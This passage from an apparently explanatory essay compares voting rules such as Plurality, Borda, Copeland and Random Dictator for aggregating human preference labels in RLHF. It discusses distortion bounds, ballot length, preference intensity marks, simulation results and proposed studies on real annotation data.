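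Plurality does better with short ballots. In the earlier vote-splitting example, a bad output, W, won with 1.1% of first places because 100 good outputs split the rest. If each annotator sees a random four of the 101 outputs, a good output wins about a quarter of the ballots it appears on, while W wins only 1.1% of the ballots it appears on. W would need support from about a quarter of annotators to win, so the ratio in this example can't be much above 3, however many outputs there are.

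When each ballot ranks only two outputs, counting first places is the same as counting pairwise votes, so Plurality becomes Borda if developers draw the pairs at random. The large gap that the theorems show between the two rules therefore depends on long ballots, which preference datasets rarely have.

Borda remains vulnerable to decoys when ballots are short, because its scores depend on every output in the comparison set, even if each annotator sees only two. The upper bound on Copeland's distortion also applies to the whole set, but it assumes a reliable majority on every pair, and a set of 100 outputs has 4,950 pairs.

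The bounds under both noise models compare a rule with the best candidate in the election, so they give no guarantee about better outputs that nobody sampled. The bound for Nash learning covers any policy within the KL limit, but it requires win rates even for pairs that no annotator has seen.

### What one comparison per person hides

If each annotator contributes one anonymous comparison, very different populations can produce the same data. Suppose that in one population half the people want long answers, half want short ones, and nobody cares about formality. In another, half want formal answers, half want informal ones, and nobody cares about length. If people without a preference choose at random, every comparison splits evenly in both populations.

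The difference matters to developers who want to avoid outputs that some people strongly dislike. A long answer of medium formality can have the same average utility in both populations, but people in the first disagree about it, while everyone in the second finds it equally acceptable.

Developers could tell the two populations apart by asking each person two questions. They could first offer a long formal answer and a short informal one, then a long informal answer and a short formal one. People in the first population choose the long answer both times or the short answer both times, while people in the second choose one long answer and one short one. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the full distribution of preferences in their linear model, but one is not enough even to measure how much utilities vary.

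An even split can also mean that nobody has a real preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that anonymous binary labels don't contain enough information to distinguish lasting disagreement from forced choices between nearly equal outputs, so a better statistical method can't solve the problem. Asking the same annotator again helps, because someone who chose at random will repeat their answer only half the time.

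Collecting this information doesn't change the winner under Borda or Copeland, because both use only pairwise totals. It is useful when developers adopt a different objective, such as penalising outputs that divide people, or train separate models for different groups.

### What a third output adds

Rankings of three or more outputs also contain information that separate pairs lack. Suppose A, B and C tie in every pairwise contest. If people who like A tend to like B about as much, C will be the favourite about half the time, and A and B about a quarter of the time each. If people's opinions of the three outputs are unrelated and equally variable, each will be the favourite about a third of the time.

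Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that no amount of pairwise data can identify how the utilities of different outputs are correlated, but choices of the best of three can. Their proof assumes that people's utilities follow a joint normal distribution. In experiments on several real datasets, they found that modelling these correlations improved predictions of individual preferences.

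These correlations affect Plurality and Random Dictator because they depend on first choices. In the example, Plurality chooses C in the first case and ties in the second, while Borda and Copeland tie in both. Longer rankings therefore give developers more rules to choose from, including the rule with a noiseless distortion of 7/3 mentioned earlier.

Longer rankings do not replace more annotators. A ranking of four outputs contains six comparisons, but all six reflect one person's tastes, which may be unusual.

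### Asking how strong a preference is

Developers can also ask people how strong their preferences are. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) lets voters mark a preference between neighbouring candidates in their ranking as strong. A preference is strong if the voter's distance to the preferred candidate is at most α times the distance to the next one. With α = 1/2, the preferred candidate must be at least twice as close.

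The marks help in the tied election described at the start, where half the voters stand at X and the other half only slightly prefer W. The voters at X mark a strong preference and the others don't, so a rule that uses the marks can choose X. For ballots like these, the worst possible ratio is 1.4 with marks, compared with 3 without them.

The general guarantee improves much less. With α = 1/2 and four candidates, Abbaszadeh and colleagues' bounds imply that no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 2.2, and their rule guarantees about 2.86. If every voter's first strong preference is for their second choice over their third, the guarantee improves to 2.5. With ten candidates, the lower bound is 2.88, close to the 3 that can be guaranteed without marks.

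All of this requires voters to mark every strong preference. If marking is optional, the best distortion guarantee remains 3, because voters might leave every preference unmarked. Optional marks can still be valuable when voters use them. With α = 1/2 and four candidates, ignoring them at least doubles the distortion for some sets of ballots.

These bounds assume that voters make no mistakes. In a large electorate with noise at θ = 2, Copeland's distortion is already at most 2 without any marks. A panel of four makes too few choices for us to infer from its mistakes how strong its preferences are. Marks may therefore be more useful for small panels, but Abbaszadeh and colleagues' theorems don't cover noisy ballots.

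Some developers already use the preference strength that annotators report in training. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes work on the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset that gives stronger preferences more weight in the Bradley-Terry loss. With two outputs, this is a weighted majority vote. If six annotators slightly prefer X, four strongly prefer W, and a strong preference counts three times, W wins 12 to 6. Developers have to choose the weights, and annotators may differ in what they call strong.

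### Typical ballots and worst cases

To see how voting rules perform on ordinary ballots, Frank and Lederer generated random ballots with 5, 10 or 15 candidates and 11 to 201 voters. For each set of ballots, they calculated the highest distortion that any distances consistent with those ballots could produce. Their averages are therefore based on typical ballots but worst-case preferences behind them. The simulated voters made no mistakes.

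When every ranking of the m candidates is equally likely and the number of voters goes to infinity, the average distortion is 2 for Random Dictator and 2 + 1/(m − 1) for any deterministic rule with a finite worst case. Copeland, Borda and Plurality are all such rules, so each averages 2.33 with four candidates. The averages are so close because the ballots contain almost no information about which candidate is better.

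Results differed when the ballots had more structure. Frank and Lederer placed voters and candidates at random points in a three-dimensional cube and compared Random Dictator with four other randomised rules, including two versions of Maximal Lotteries. Random Dictator was clearly the worst on average, and adding voters hardly helped. Frank and Lederer suggest that it misses strong compromise candidates because it uses only voters' first choices.

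The pattern was similar in real rankings of songs on Spotify, where each country counted as a voter. These elections had about 20 songs and 40 to 50 voters. Random Dictator often did significantly worse than the other rules, whose results were close together.

The worst-case bounds would not have predicted these results. Random Dictator and one version of Maximal Lotteries both have a worst-case distortion of 3, but Maximal Lotteries did much better on structured ballots. The two versions of Maximal Lotteries have worst cases of 3 and 4, yet their averages were almost identical. The experiments support the theorems on noisy rankings in finding that Random Dictator performs poorly, but they didn't include Copeland, Borda or Plurality, so they can't help developers choose among those three.

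### Comparing the rules on real annotations

Direct comparisons of voting rules in alignment research have mostly ranked whole models. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), Borda, Copeland, Bradley-Terry, Plackett-Luce and Kemeny all ranked a small Llama model and four fine-tuned versions of it in the same order. This is reassuring for leaderboards, but the rules could still disagree about individual outputs, because a model's overall score averages over many prompts.

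*Whose Gold?* reports that when different groups of annotators judged the same items, their preferences reversed on 29.8% of them. The groups still ranked the models identically under four of the five scoring conventions tested, which suggests how much disagreement averaging can hide. A reward model trains on the individual items, so the choice of annotators or voting rule may still matter for training even when groups agree on the best model.

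Other evidence suggests that the rule can matter. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examined 107 prompts with three annotators each. On 79.4% of the prompts, at least two annotators found more than one response acceptable. A ranked ahead of B and C overall when only the single best-supported response for each prompt was counted, but B ranked first when every response with majority support was counted. This compares choosing a single winner with a form of approval voting, so it doesn't measure differences among the four rules.

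None of these studies measures how often Copeland, Borda, Plurality and Random Dictator choose different outputs for the same prompt. CoVal's ballots are suitable for measuring this. In a follow-up study, Hitzig and colleagues ordered responses by their average position in participants' rankings, which is the Borda rule, but did not compare the result with other rules.

Researchers could first calculate each rule's winner for all 986 prompts, counting ties separately from disagreements. Repeating this with random panels of 3, 5 and 10 participants would show how many annotators it takes for the rules to pick different winners. CoVal's prompts are deliberately contested, so researchers would also need rankings for ordinary requests, where the rules probably agree more often.

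When the rules pick different winners, rankings alone can't show which winner is better. A separate group of people would have to rate the same four responses on a numerical scale, so that researchers could compare the winners' average ratings. That comparison would still depend on people using the scale in similar ways.

The last step would be to train a reward model on each kind of label, then train policies from the same reference model with the same KL limit. New participants could then rate the policies' answers to new prompts. This would test the parts of RLHF that the voting theorems don't cover, since a rule that chooses better outputs on the original prompts might not produce a better policy.
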